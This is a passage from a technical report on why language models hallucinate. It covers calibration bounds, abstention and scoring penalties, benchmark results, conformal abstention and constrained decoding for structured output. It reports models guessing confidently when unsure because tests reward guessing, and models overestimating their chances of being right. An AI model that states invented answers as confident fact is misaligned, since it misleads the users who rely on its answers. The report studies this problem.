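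Ordinary training doesn't lead to models like these, because it pushes δ towards zero. During pretraining, the first and longest stage, the developer minimizes cross-entropy, a loss that is high when the model gives a low probability to text that actually occurs. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the slope of this loss as all the probabilities above the threshold are scaled up or down together. If the slope isn't zero, some rescaling would reduce the loss, so a model flexible enough to make that adjustment should end up with a small δ.

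### A bound for one-off facts

To put a number on the error rate, Kalai and colleagues consider prompts that each ask for one arbitrary fact, such as a person's birthday. The correct answers are random and independent, so one person's birthday is no clue to another's. The training data has N examples, some of which may be "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of prompts with exactly one answer in the training data, not counting "I don't know", divided by N. Then for any training method, with a probability of at least 99%,

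err ≥ sr − 2/min_c|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to prompt c, and "min" picks the prompt with the fewest.

Kalai and colleagues prove this in the paper's supplement. If a person's birthday is missing from the training data, it has no effect on the trained model, so we can treat it as if it were drawn at random after training. The model's expected score on that person in the validity test is then no better than a coin toss, whatever labels it has given to the 365 dates. So err_iiv is at least about half the missing mass. Doubling this lower bound gives the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

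Suppose 20% of the training examples are singletons and each person has 364 wrong dates. The bound depends heavily on the amount of data:

| | N = 10,000 | N = 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Minus 2/364 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Minus (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | 90.3% | 1.5% |
| Lower bound on errors, if δ = 0 | −70.8% | 18.0% |

With 10,000 examples, the lower bound on the error rate is negative, so it is uninformative. It becomes positive at about 330,000 examples. At 100 million, a perfectly calibrated model must answer wrongly at least 18% of the time.

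Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is at most sr − sr/(max_c|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N, again with a probability of at least 99%. This upper bound is 20.1% in the larger case, which leaves little room to improve the lower bound. The method memorizes every birthday in the training data and guesses at random for everyone else. It also outputs "I don't know" exactly as often as that answer appears in the training text, whether or not it has seen the birthday. Adding more "I don't know" answers to the training text therefore doesn't solve the problem, because a calibrated model will copy how often people decline to answer without necessarily declining the questions it can't answer.

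The 18% error rate is an average over prompts weighted by their frequency in the training data, where Einstein comes up often. People who ask mostly about obscure relatives should expect a higher rate.

### Capitals, citations and letters

The singleton rate differs greatly between kinds of fact. Country capitals appear many times in the training data, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the bound does not imply any errors. Models rarely get them wrong. A private person's birthday or date of death may appear only once, for example in an obituary.

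Invented citations are harder to explain this way. They have been among the most notorious hallucinations, and in 2023 a US court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting legal research with made-up cases. People publish to be noticed, so an article's title usually appears on its author's web page, in publication indexes and in other articles' reference lists. Kalai and Vempala infer that few citations appear only once in the training data, and that these errors must have another cause. One candidate is limited capacity, since a model has to fit article titles into the same parameters as everything else it learns. The inference is plausible but untested, because they reason from how publishing works and give no count. If this is right, a simple database of titles built from the same training data would fix many of these errors.

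The validity test covers this kind of failure too, because a poor model can fail it even on facts it has seen many times. Let opt be the lowest test error that any model of a given type can achieve. If each prompt has exactly one valid answer and at least C possible answers, and "I don't know" isn't one of them, then

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C)·opt

Kalai and colleagues apply this to trigram models, an older type that predicts each word from only the previous two. In their example, the model must choose "her mind" or "his mind" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". Both prompts end in the same two words, so the model assigns the same probabilities to the choices in each case. Here C is 2 and opt is 1/2, and the model must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. This bound has no δ, so poor calibration can't lower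 it. A required schema field poses the same kind of multiple-choice problem when it has a fixed list of values, only one of them correct, and can't be left empty.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a modern example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint of the same paper. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. Such models receive the word as tokens like "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one D. The preprint also mentions falsehoods in the training data and prompts unlike anything in that data as further causes.

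In this report's terms, this theory is about factuality, and it leaves failures of faithfulness, where a model misreports a document it has been given, such as an invoice, largely unexplained. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for such errors, because software could in principle compare the output with the source and discard whatever doesn't match.

### Calibrated models only

Kalai and Vempala say explicitly that *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* doesn't make hallucination inevitable, though the title is easy to read as a claim about every language model. The preprint's counterexample is a system that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated.

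Chatbots go through further training after pretraining, partly to reduce hallucination, and this training need not keep them calibrated. Kalai and colleagues write that "aligned models should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". Calibration is usually desirable, but here it means matching the frequencies of the training text. A model that says "I don't know" much more often than people write it is therefore miscalibrated, even if it judges its own chances of being right perfectly.

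OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions are consistent with this account. The model was well calibrated after pretraining and noticeably less so after reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward good answers. Kalai and Vempala note that calibration on a multiple-choice exam is slightly different from the kind their theorem covers. Losing calibration makes a lower error rate possible but doesn't guarantee it, since a model that is certain of a wrong answer is also miscalibrated. Because the usual benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", developers have an incentive to build models that guess.

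### Making a model miscalibrated on purpose

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by building training sets with chosen singleton rates. They started with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. The training examples were film facts from the IMDb database, each with an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. Each model trained on 10,000 examples and generated 10,000 more, and any combination that wasn't a true fact counted as a hallucination. As the singleton rate went from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose almost linearly from about 0 to about 50%. The hallucination rate could stay well below the singleton rate without violating the bound because miscalibration also rose.

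Next they used smaller training sets of 5,000 examples, held the singleton rate fixed, and gave some examples extra weight, which makes a model overconfident about them. In some of the bigram models, extra weight on 312 examples, about 6% of the data, halved the hallucination rate.

They also tested this on four small transformer models, the type behind modern chatbots, using synthetic biographies that gave details such as each person's birth date, home town, college and job. With a singleton rate of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training. In T5-Small, the hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions about the people stayed roughly level after the change, but would have kept improving slowly without the repetition.

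In the two GPT-2 models, repeating examples late in training increased hallucination, and repeating them early reduced it by only 8–10%. GPT-2 has the same basic design as most current chatbots, so its figures are probably the better guide to how those chatbots would respond, though all four models are tiny by today's standards.

The hallucination rate is also measured on free generation, in which no prompt specifies the person. A model can therefore improve its score by writing more often about people whose biographies it has seen many times. Miao and Kearns acknowledge that a model may come to produce the repeated facts too often. An improvement of this kind is little help to a user who asks about a particular person.

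### Models that say something new

*Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) shows that, in Kalai and Vempala's framework, giving up calibration is not enough for a model to avoid hallucination. A model innovates, in the paper's sense, if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. Let K be the largest possible number of true statements, and |U| the number of statements outside the training data. With probability at least 1 − K/|U|, a model that innovates also gives some probability to falsehoods. On average, at least that fraction of its new output is false. Since false statements vastly outnumber true ones, the fraction is close to 1.

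The proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so the model has no basis for choosing between them. If it spreads its probability widely, most of that probability goes to false statements, and if it puts it all on one statement, that statement is almost certainly false. More data doesn't help as long as the model keeps generating new statements. In this framework, a model can avoid hallucination entirely only by generating nothing that isn't in the training data.

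But this argument depends heavily on the assumption that training data contains no clues about unseen statements. Training data often does contain such clues, as it does in arithmetic, and most useful new writing draws on clues of some kind. The assumption is about right for birthdays, but it is plainly wrong for much of what people ask chatbots.

It didn't hold in an experiment by Das and Srivastava. They trained simple models, which predict each word from the previous one to six words, on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of new sentences closely matched the share that judges rejected, whether the judge was a person or one of four language models. But the judges only decided whether a text could be a review. Models that use so few previous words write a lot of gibberish, so the experiment provides little evidence about plausible falsehoods.

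They suggest that a model may be able to say new things and still hallucinate less if someone checks its outputs and the developer adjusts the model based on that feedback.

### Always valid, or able to say everything valid

Other results address the same tension without using probability. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game between an adversary and a generator. The adversary secretly picks a "language", meaning any infinite set of valid strings, from a list that both players have. It reveals the valid strings one at a time, in any order, as long as each one eventually appears. After each string, the generator must produce a valid string that hasn't appeared yet, and it is never told whether it succeeded. The generator wins if it makes only finitely many mistakes.

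Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a single algorithm wins this game for every countable list of languages, meaning any list that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This was surprising because Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that it is usually impossible to identify which language the adversary picked, no matter how many examples are given. The generator can win without identifying the language because it only needs to find some part of it that is safe to generate from.

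A generator that avoids mistakes may leave out valid strings. Suppose the strings are integers, and the language is either all the integers or all those from some starting point upwards. If the adversary has revealed 12, 9 and 15, the generator can safely output 16, because every language on the list that contains 15 also contains 16. It can keep counting up forever without a mistake, but it will never output 3, which may well be valid.

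Now suppose the generator must also have breadth, meaning that from some point on it can produce every remaining valid integer and no invalid ones. The adversary can always prevent this. It reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the generator's possible outputs are exactly the remaining integers above 0. (If that never happens, the generator has failed on the language that starts at 0.) Then it reveals −1 and carries on upwards until the possible outputs are exactly what remains of the language that starts at −1. It does the same with −2, −3 and so on, eventually revealing every integer, so the language was all the integers. But the generator's possible outputs have repeatedly left out infinitely many of them.

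Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that the same thing happens for every list of languages that can't be identified in Gold and Angluin's sense, which includes most of the interesting ones. Their proof covers any generator for which a program can decide whether the generator could ever produce a given string, including current language models and anything else that writes one token at a time. It also holds when the examples are drawn at random instead of chosen by an adversary. In *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), they removed the condition on the generator. They also showed that weakening breadth to let the generator miss finitely many valid strings helps with some lists, but not with the regular languages, a class far simpler than any human language.

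It is less clear how much this matters for real models. The generator has to succeed on every language on the list, including the most awkward. It also fails if it could produce even one invalid string, however improbable, so the theorem gives no error rate. And many applications don't need breadth. A model that reads invoices can be useful without being able to state every truth about them.

The theorem also depends on the generator seeing only valid examples. Kalavasis and colleagues show that if the generator also sees invalid strings, labelled as such, it can have both validity and breadth for any countable list. They take this as a reason to think that feedback after pretraining, when people or programs mark bad outputs, can reduce hallucination without making a model much narrower. In the game with integers, one invalid example can be enough, because a generator that has seen that 0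 is valid and −1 is not can work out that the language starts at 0.

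## Can a model avoid hallucinating by declining to answer?

OpenAI says it can. In the company's announcement of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues call it a misconception that hallucinations are inevitable, writing that "they are not, because language models can abstain when uncertain".

None of the theorems discussed so far rules out avoiding hallucination by declining to answer. But a model that declines everything is useless, so this approach is useful only if the model still answers a good share of the questions it gets. Such a model has to decline only the questions it would get wrong. Abstaining "when uncertain" achieves this only if the model is uncertain about its wrong answers.

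Even a model that judges its own chances perfectly can't eliminate errors among the questions it answers, unless there are questions on which it cannot be wrong. Suppose such a model receives 1,000 questions, and its chance of being right is 99% on 600 of them, 92% on 200 and 40% on the other 200. If it answers only when it is at least 90% sure, it answers 800 questions and gets about 22 wrong. It also declines 200 questions, about 80 of which it would have got right. If it must be at least 95% sure, the errors fall to about 6, but it declines about 264 questions it would have got right. It can reach zero errors only by declining everything, because it is not completely sure of any answer. The question-and-answer database and calculator described earlier can answer some questions with no chance of error, but a chatbot that answers from memory can't.

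Real models estimate their chances of being right less accurately, though they often have some relevant information. When Kalai and colleagues asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Adam Kalai's PhD dissertation, it gave three different titles, all wrong. The disagreement was a clear sign that the chatbot did not have the answer, but it guessed instead of declining.

### Why the usual tests reward guessing

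Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while answering "I don't know" always scores zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that declining to answer is never the best choice under this scoring, because whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, at least one plausible answer has some chance of being right.

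They also examined ten influential evaluations and found that only WildBench gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. In WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. The grading instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that may contain hallucinations, so "I don't know" may still score lower than a partly invented answer. SWE-bench, a test of software repair, scores a wrong fix and an admission of uncertainty the same.

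Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, also reports how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. This measure is not a remedy for hallucination, because a model could get a perfect result by answering every question wrongly and stating 0% confidence in each answer.

Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models, so behavior that raises the scores is likely to persist. Developers also care about the scores they publish. Fortune (2026) quoted a disclaimer from OpenAI that its published scores for GPT-6 Astra "are the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result across all settings for how long the model reasons. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told the magazine that rerunning evaluations under different conditions takes little time and helps with marketing.

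Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer 63.2%. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors.

### How sure is sure enough?

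The classic remedy, familiar from school exams, is to deduct points for wrong answers. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −L. If a model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero when p(1 + L) is greater than L, so the model should answer only if p is above the threshold

t = L/(1 + L)

The table applies this to four penalties and shows what happens to a model that answers when it is 60% sure.

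| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score from answering at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

An examiner can get the same effect by giving one point for a correct answer, t points for an abstention, and nothing for a wrong answer. If t is 0.75, a guess is worthwhile only when it has more than a 75% chance of being correct.

The right penalty depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for an elevator. For the firm with the invoices, suppose a correct entry saves a clerk one minute compared with a blank, and a wrong entry adds nine minutes of work. Then the penalty L is 9, and the model should leave the payment method blank unless it is at least 90% sure.

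Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. Ordinary "closed" tests don't indicate whether the examiner prefers a best guess or no answer. With an open rubric, a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high.

They tried this on the two OpenAI models by telling them that only right answers earned credit and asking for a best guess. GPT-5-mini then declined only 1.5% of the questions. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its error rate rose to 76.7%. Attempting the roughly 62% of questions it had previously declined therefore added about 6 points of accuracy and 56 points of error. By normally declining those questions, it prevents about ten errors for every right answer it misses, which is better for almost any purpose.

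### Testing four models with a stated penalty

In the same paper's main experiment, run in February 2026, Kalai and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 every SimpleQA question, with and without a stated penalty. They then repeated the test with a consistency check, in which each model answered twice independently and then judged whether its two answers agreed. The model kept its first answer if they did and abstained otherwise. When the stated penalty was zero, abstaining had no benefit, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead.

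Each cell gives the average score without the check, followed by the score with it:

| | Unstated, L = 0 | Unstated, L = 1 | Stated, L = 0 | Stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

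The check lowered every model's score in the first column, ordinary accuracy, so a developer who looked only at that column would reject it. The check raised every score in the other three columns.

The first two columns also show how many answers were wrong, because with a penalty of 1 the score equals the share right minus the share wrong. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check reduced wrong answers from about 28% of the questions to 9%, and right answers from 71% to 61%. Wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14% for GPT-5 and from 47% to 15% for Grok 4. They fell less for Claude Opus 4.5, from about 30% to 20%, because it already declined about a third of the questions. Across the four models, the check prevented roughly two to four wrong answers for each right answer lost.

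However, about 13% of the answers that Gemini 3 Pro still gave after the check were wrong, as were about 37% of those from Claude Opus 4.5. A check for agreement cannot catch an error when a model gives the same wrong answer twice.

The results at higher penalties are the least favourable to OpenAI's position. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so each would have done better by declining every question. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. Putting better incentives in the question was therefore not sufficient, because the models overestimated their chances of being right. The consistency check helped at these penalties too.

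This doesn't refute the argument about incentives, since developers had presumably trained and selected all four models on tests that reward guessing. If a developer used the penalized score as the training reward, the model's best strategy would be to answer only above the threshold. But the model would still need to learn which of its answers fall below that threshold.

Kalai and colleagues also concede that closed tests are closer to real use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be. Besides answering or declining, a model can say "I would guess", but none of these scores reward that.

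### Guessing in late 2026

Newer models have improved a great deal, though they differ widely in how often they guess. The best recent figures come from a test that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AA-Omniscience*. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score is the share of questions answered correctly minus the share answered wrongly, which amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked Claude 4.1 Opus first with a score only slightly above zero. By late 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 67 on a revised version of the test, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page.

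The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly, so a model that is seldom wrong can still have a high rate. For example, a model with 90 right answers, 6 wrong ones and 4 abstentions has a rate of 60%. A model with 10 right answers, 9 wrong ones and 81 abstentions has a rate of only 10%, even though it makes more errors.

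According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than Astra. The table lists these rates beside accuracy. Its limits and approximate figures come from simple arithmetic on the published scores and rankings.

| | Hallucination rate | Accuracy | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
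|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | about 57% | 79% | about 12% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | at most 77% | at least 13% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | at most 66% | at most about 4% |

Versions of Fable 5.2 had the three best overall scores, the lowest of which was 64, so Argon scored at most 64. Argon gave so few wrong answers that a score this low means it got no more than about 66% of the questions right.

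Argon therefore makes far fewer errors than Fable 5.2, but it gives at least 13 fewer right answers per hundred questions. Some of that gap may exist because Argon learned fewer facts, but the figures can't separate this from questions it declined but could have answered correctly. Fable scores higher at a penalty of 1, but at a penalty of 9 the same answers would put it about 29 points below zero, which is worse than if it had declined every question. Argon would stay above zero at that penalty if its accuracy is at least 30%. Fable might abstain more if the prompt stated the penalty.

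Even a small model can have a low hallucination rate. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Presumably, it can answer few of the questions correctly and declines nearly all the rest. Kalai and colleagues anticipated this with the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no ability in Māori can decline, but one with a little ability has to assess whether it is enough to answer the question.

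Comparing successive models from the same company gives some idea of how many right answers are lost when a model becomes more cautious. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported a 38-point drop in the rate from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's example shows that a developer can cut guessing sharply without a net loss of right answers. But a new model usually also knows more, which can hide right answers lost to caution. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% doesn't necessarily mean that it guesses more than GPT-6 Astra, because Artificial Analysis tested it on a newer version without the questions that had become too easy.

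### A guarantee on the error rate

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that provides a guarantee, which a firm may want instead of a good test result. The method gives each question a confidence score, such as one based on how well several of the model's answers agree. The model answers if the score reaches a threshold λ and abstains otherwise.

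To choose λ, the developer collects n questions with known answers, drawn from the same distribution as the questions users will ask. In its simplest form, the rule is to use the lowest threshold at which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here k is the number of those questions that the model answers wrongly at that threshold, and α is the highest error rate the developer will accept. With 999 questions and a limit of 5%, the developer can lower the threshold until the model gets 49 of them wrong.

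The guarantee works because a user's next question is like one more draw from the same pile. The rule assumes the worst about it, namely that the model will get it wrong, which is why k has 1 added to it. That makes at most 50 errors among 1,000 questions. The new question is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its chance of being an error is at most 5%. (The full proof also has to handle the fact that the developer sets the threshold without seeing the new question.)

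The method limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including the ones the model declines. If the model answers only a fifth of the questions, a 5% limit allows up to a quarter of its answers to be wrong.

The guarantee also holds when the confidence score is no better than chance. If a model would get 60% of questions right, the method can meet the 5% limit by letting it answer about one question in eight, but 40% of those answers will still be wrong. The method is useful when the score separates right answers from wrong ones. In experiments, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues kept the error rate within its limit on several sets of questions. On one set with long answers, their method abstained significantly less often than methods that use the probability the model assigns to its answer. On TriviaQA, which has short answers, it performed about the same as those methods.

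This method can guarantee zero errors only if the model abstains every time. Even if the model makes no errors on the 999 questions, (0 + 1)/(999 + 1) is 0.1%, and a larger set lowers that figure but never to zero. The bound is also an average, so the errors may all fall on one kind of question. A firm could keep its overall rate under 1% while the model misreads most of the invoices from one small supplier.

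The developer also needs a way to decide whether an answer matches the correct one, since "Paris" and "the city of Paris" should count as the same. The method uses a similarity measure with its own threshold, and *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) explains how to set both thresholds from one set of questions. If wrong answers pass as matches, the true error rate can exceed the limit.

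The most fragile assumption is that future questions will resemble the ones used to set the threshold. A firm could set the threshold using last year's invoices and let the model leave doubtful fields empty, but the guarantee would no longer apply if next year's invoices came from different suppliers or used a new layout.

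## How is a schema enforced, and what does enforcement guarantee?

Constrained decoding guarantees only the form of the output, but this guarantee holds for every output, regardless of the question or the quality of the model. Conformal abstention, by contrast, limits only an average error rate.

### From a schema to a mask

Before generation starts, the provider's software compiles the schema into rules for quickly testing a partial output. Outlines, an open-source tool, compiles the schema into a finite state machine, according to *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026). This machine has a fixed number of states, such as "inside the first key" or "expecting a number", and rules for moving between them.

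A state machine with a fixed number of states can't track unlimited nesting, as in a web page whose sections contain further sections. OpenAI therefore uses a context-free grammar, a set of rules that can refer to themselves (*Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, 2024). Software can check text against such a grammar with a pushdown automaton, a state machine plus a stack that records every unclosed bracket.

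The model computes a probability for every token as usual. The software works out which tokens could still lead to valid output, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. It then draws the next token at random using these new probabilities. Programmers call the list of blocked and unblocked tokens a mask.

In symbols, let L be the set of strings that the compiled schema allows, and let u be the text so far. A token v may come next if at least one string in L begins with u followed by v. The token that marks the end may come next only if u is itself in L. (*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states these conditions formally.) If A(u) is the set of tokens that may come next and p(v | x, u) is the model's probability for v after the prompt x, the new probability is

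q(v | x, u) = p(v | x, u) / Σ_{w∈A(u)} p(w | x, u) if v is in A(u), and 0 otherwise

### Tracing one invoice

In this example, the invoice marked "paid by bank transfer" is for 120 euros. The schema requires a "method" field, which must be card, cash or cheque, and a "total" field, which must be a number. To keep the trace short, we assume the fields come in this order and the grammar allows no spaces.

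| Text so far | Tokens that may come next |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | `{` or `{"` |
| `{"` | `method`, or a shorter piece such as `met` |
| `{"method":"` | `card`, `cash`, `cheque`, or a piece such as `ca` |
| `{"method":"card","total":` | a minus sign or digits |
| `{"method":"card","total":120` | more digits, a decimal point, an exponent or `}` |
| `{"method":"card","total":120}` | only the end marker |

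The third row is where the model has to pick a payment method. Suppose that it has read the invoice correctly and gives "bank" a probability of 90%. If we treat each payment method as one token and ignore the shorter pieces, the mask might change the probabilities like this:

| Token | Before the mask | After the mask |
|---|---|---|
| bank | 90% | 0% |
| card | 6% | 75% |
| cash | 1% | 12.5% |
| cheque | 1% | 12.5% |
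| all others | 2% | 0% |

The three permitted tokens had a combined probability of 8%, so the software divides each of their probabilities by 0.08. The model now writes "card" three times out of four, although the original probability of that answer was only 6%.

A naive program would test every token in the model's vocabulary at every step. *XGrammar* (2024) describes another open-source engine, which avoids most of this work. For the vast majority of tokens, the automaton's current position is enough to decide whether they may come next, so the engine computes those answers in advance and stores them. During generation, it checks only the remaining tokens against the full stack.

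Enforcement can save time. After `{"` in the trace, the only possible key is "method", so the software can write it without running the model. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) timed several engines on schemas for function calls. With Guidance, an engine that skips forced steps this way, generation took about 6 milliseconds per token, compared with 15 without any constraint. With Outlines, another engine, it took 30 milliseconds.

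### Why the guarantee holds

Enforcement allows a new token only if the resulting text is still the beginning of at least one valid string, and it allows the end marker only when the text is a complete valid string. So any completed output is a string that the schema allows. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (2024) proves this for a large class of grammars, and adds that the model can still generate any output that matches the grammar.

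The argument doesn't depend on anything the model has learned. A model with random weights might never finish an invoice, but any invoice it did finish would also match the schema.

The output might not finish, because the mask only limits what may come next. In the trace, the total can have any number of digits, so the model could keep adding them. A similar problem can arise in JSON mode, since JSON allows spaces and line breaks between its elements. OpenAI warns that unless the prompt explicitly asks for JSON, the model may produce "an unending stream of whitespace" until it reaches the token limit. Its software returns an error if the word "JSON" appears nowhere in the conversation.

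### Prompt, JSON mode and strict mode

The three settings differ in what they rule out. The last column gives an output that each would still let through for the invoice.

| Setting | Output it rules out | Output it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Schema in the prompt | None | `Payment method: bank transfer` |
| JSON mode | Anything that isn't valid JSON | `{"payment_type":"bank transfer"}` |
| Strict mode | Anything outside the enforced schema | `{"method":"card","total":120}` |

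*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) compared close equivalents of these settings on about a hundred instructions, each with its own schema and a correct answer. For every model tested, a grammar built from the schema did significantly better than a general JSON grammar, which did better than no constraint.

When OpenAI introduced strict mode in August 2024, it reported that gpt-4o-2024-08-06 matched the schema in 100% of cases on the company's own test of complex schemas, while the older gpt-4-0613 scored below 40%. Most of that improvement came from a better model, although the figures are often quoted as the effect of strict mode. OpenAI had also trained the newer model to follow complicated schemas, and it scored 93% with no constraint. Constrained decoding added the last 7 points, which matter to developers because without them about one output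 in fourteen would break the schema and could crash a program that relies on it.

*XGrammar-2* (2026) shows the effect of enforcement more clearly because it tested the same models with and without it. The models had to produce tool calls, which are structured requests that another program carries out, such as a database search. Without enforcement, four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters produced schema-valid calls between 22% and 67% of the time. With enforcement, every call they made was schema-valid, and the largest model's overall accuracy rose from 46% to 86%. The remaining 14% must therefore be cases in which it made no call or made a schema-valid call that was wrong.

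### What the main providers offer in 2026

A few years ago, developers relied on careful prompting and repeated retries to get output in the right format, according to *ClaimDB* (2026). Most major providers now offer strict enforcement. Anthropic's began as a public beta for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 and now works with all Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*. Google has extended JSON Schema support to all actively supported Gemini models, and Amazon's cloud service offers strict enforcement for Claude and open-weight models.

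Each provider supports only part of the JSON Schema standard, and the parts differ. The table is based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation and on Google's *Structured outputs*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum for numbers | Yes, except on fine-tuned models | No | Yes |
| Fields the model may leave out | None, but a field can allow null | Up to 24 per request | Yes |
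| Limits on size | 5,000 fields, 10 levels of nesting, 1,000 listed values | 20 strict tools, 16 fields with alternative types, and a cap on the compiled grammar | May reject very large or deeply nested schemas |

OpenAI accepts recursive schemas, such as one for web pages with sections inside sections, but Anthropic does not. Differences like this are one reason *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* left the providers' strict modes out of its comparison.

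Optional fields make a schema slower to compile because the grammar has to cover the output both with and without each of them. Anthropic says each one roughly doubles part of the grammar. Its software stops compiling a schema after 180 seconds.

### Refusals, cut-offs and weakened schemas

OpenAI and Anthropic both let a refusal override the schema. If a model declines a request for safety reasons, OpenAI puts the model's explanation in a separate "refusal" field. Anthropic returns the refusal with the usual status code for a successful request and a note that the model stopped because it refused. A program that checks only the status code will therefore try to read the refusal as data that fits the schema.

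Output can also hit the length limit. If generation stops at `{"method":"card","tot`, the mask has worked correctly at every step, but the result is only the beginning of a valid string. Both companies report why generation stopped, so the developer can detect this and retry with a higher limit.

The enforced schema may also be weaker than the one the developer wrote. Suppose the firm requires every total to be at least zero. Anthropic's system can't enforce a minimum, and a request that includes one returns an error. Most of Anthropic's helper libraries avoid the error by removing the minimum and mentioning it in the field's description instead. The mask will then allow a total of −120. Some of these libraries check the finished output against the original schema, which catches the mistake.

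Anthropic also documents an exception for listed values, whose capitalization its strict mode does not guarantee. In its example, the schema lists "Conversation topic 3", but the output may contain "Conversation Topic 3". That output violates the schema, yet the response arrives with no error or warning. This is harmless if the developer's program ignores capitalization, as Anthropic recommends, but a program that looks for an exact match will fail.

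When OpenAI launched its version, it also warned that tool calls might not match their schemas if a model made several at once, and it advised developers to turn off simultaneous calls.

### How much of a schema do the engines enforce?

An engine can accept a schema without enforcing all of it, so Geng and colleagues measured acceptance and enforcement separately. They collected 9,558 real schemas, most of them from public code on GitHub, and tested four open-source engines and the services of OpenAI and Google. Declared coverage is the share of schemas an engine accepts without an error. The compliance rate is the share of those accepted schemas for which the test output was valid.

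Each cell gives declared coverage, then the compliance rate:

| | Function calls | GitHub, 10–30 fields | GitHub, 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 100%, 90% | 100%, 65% | 100%, 13% |
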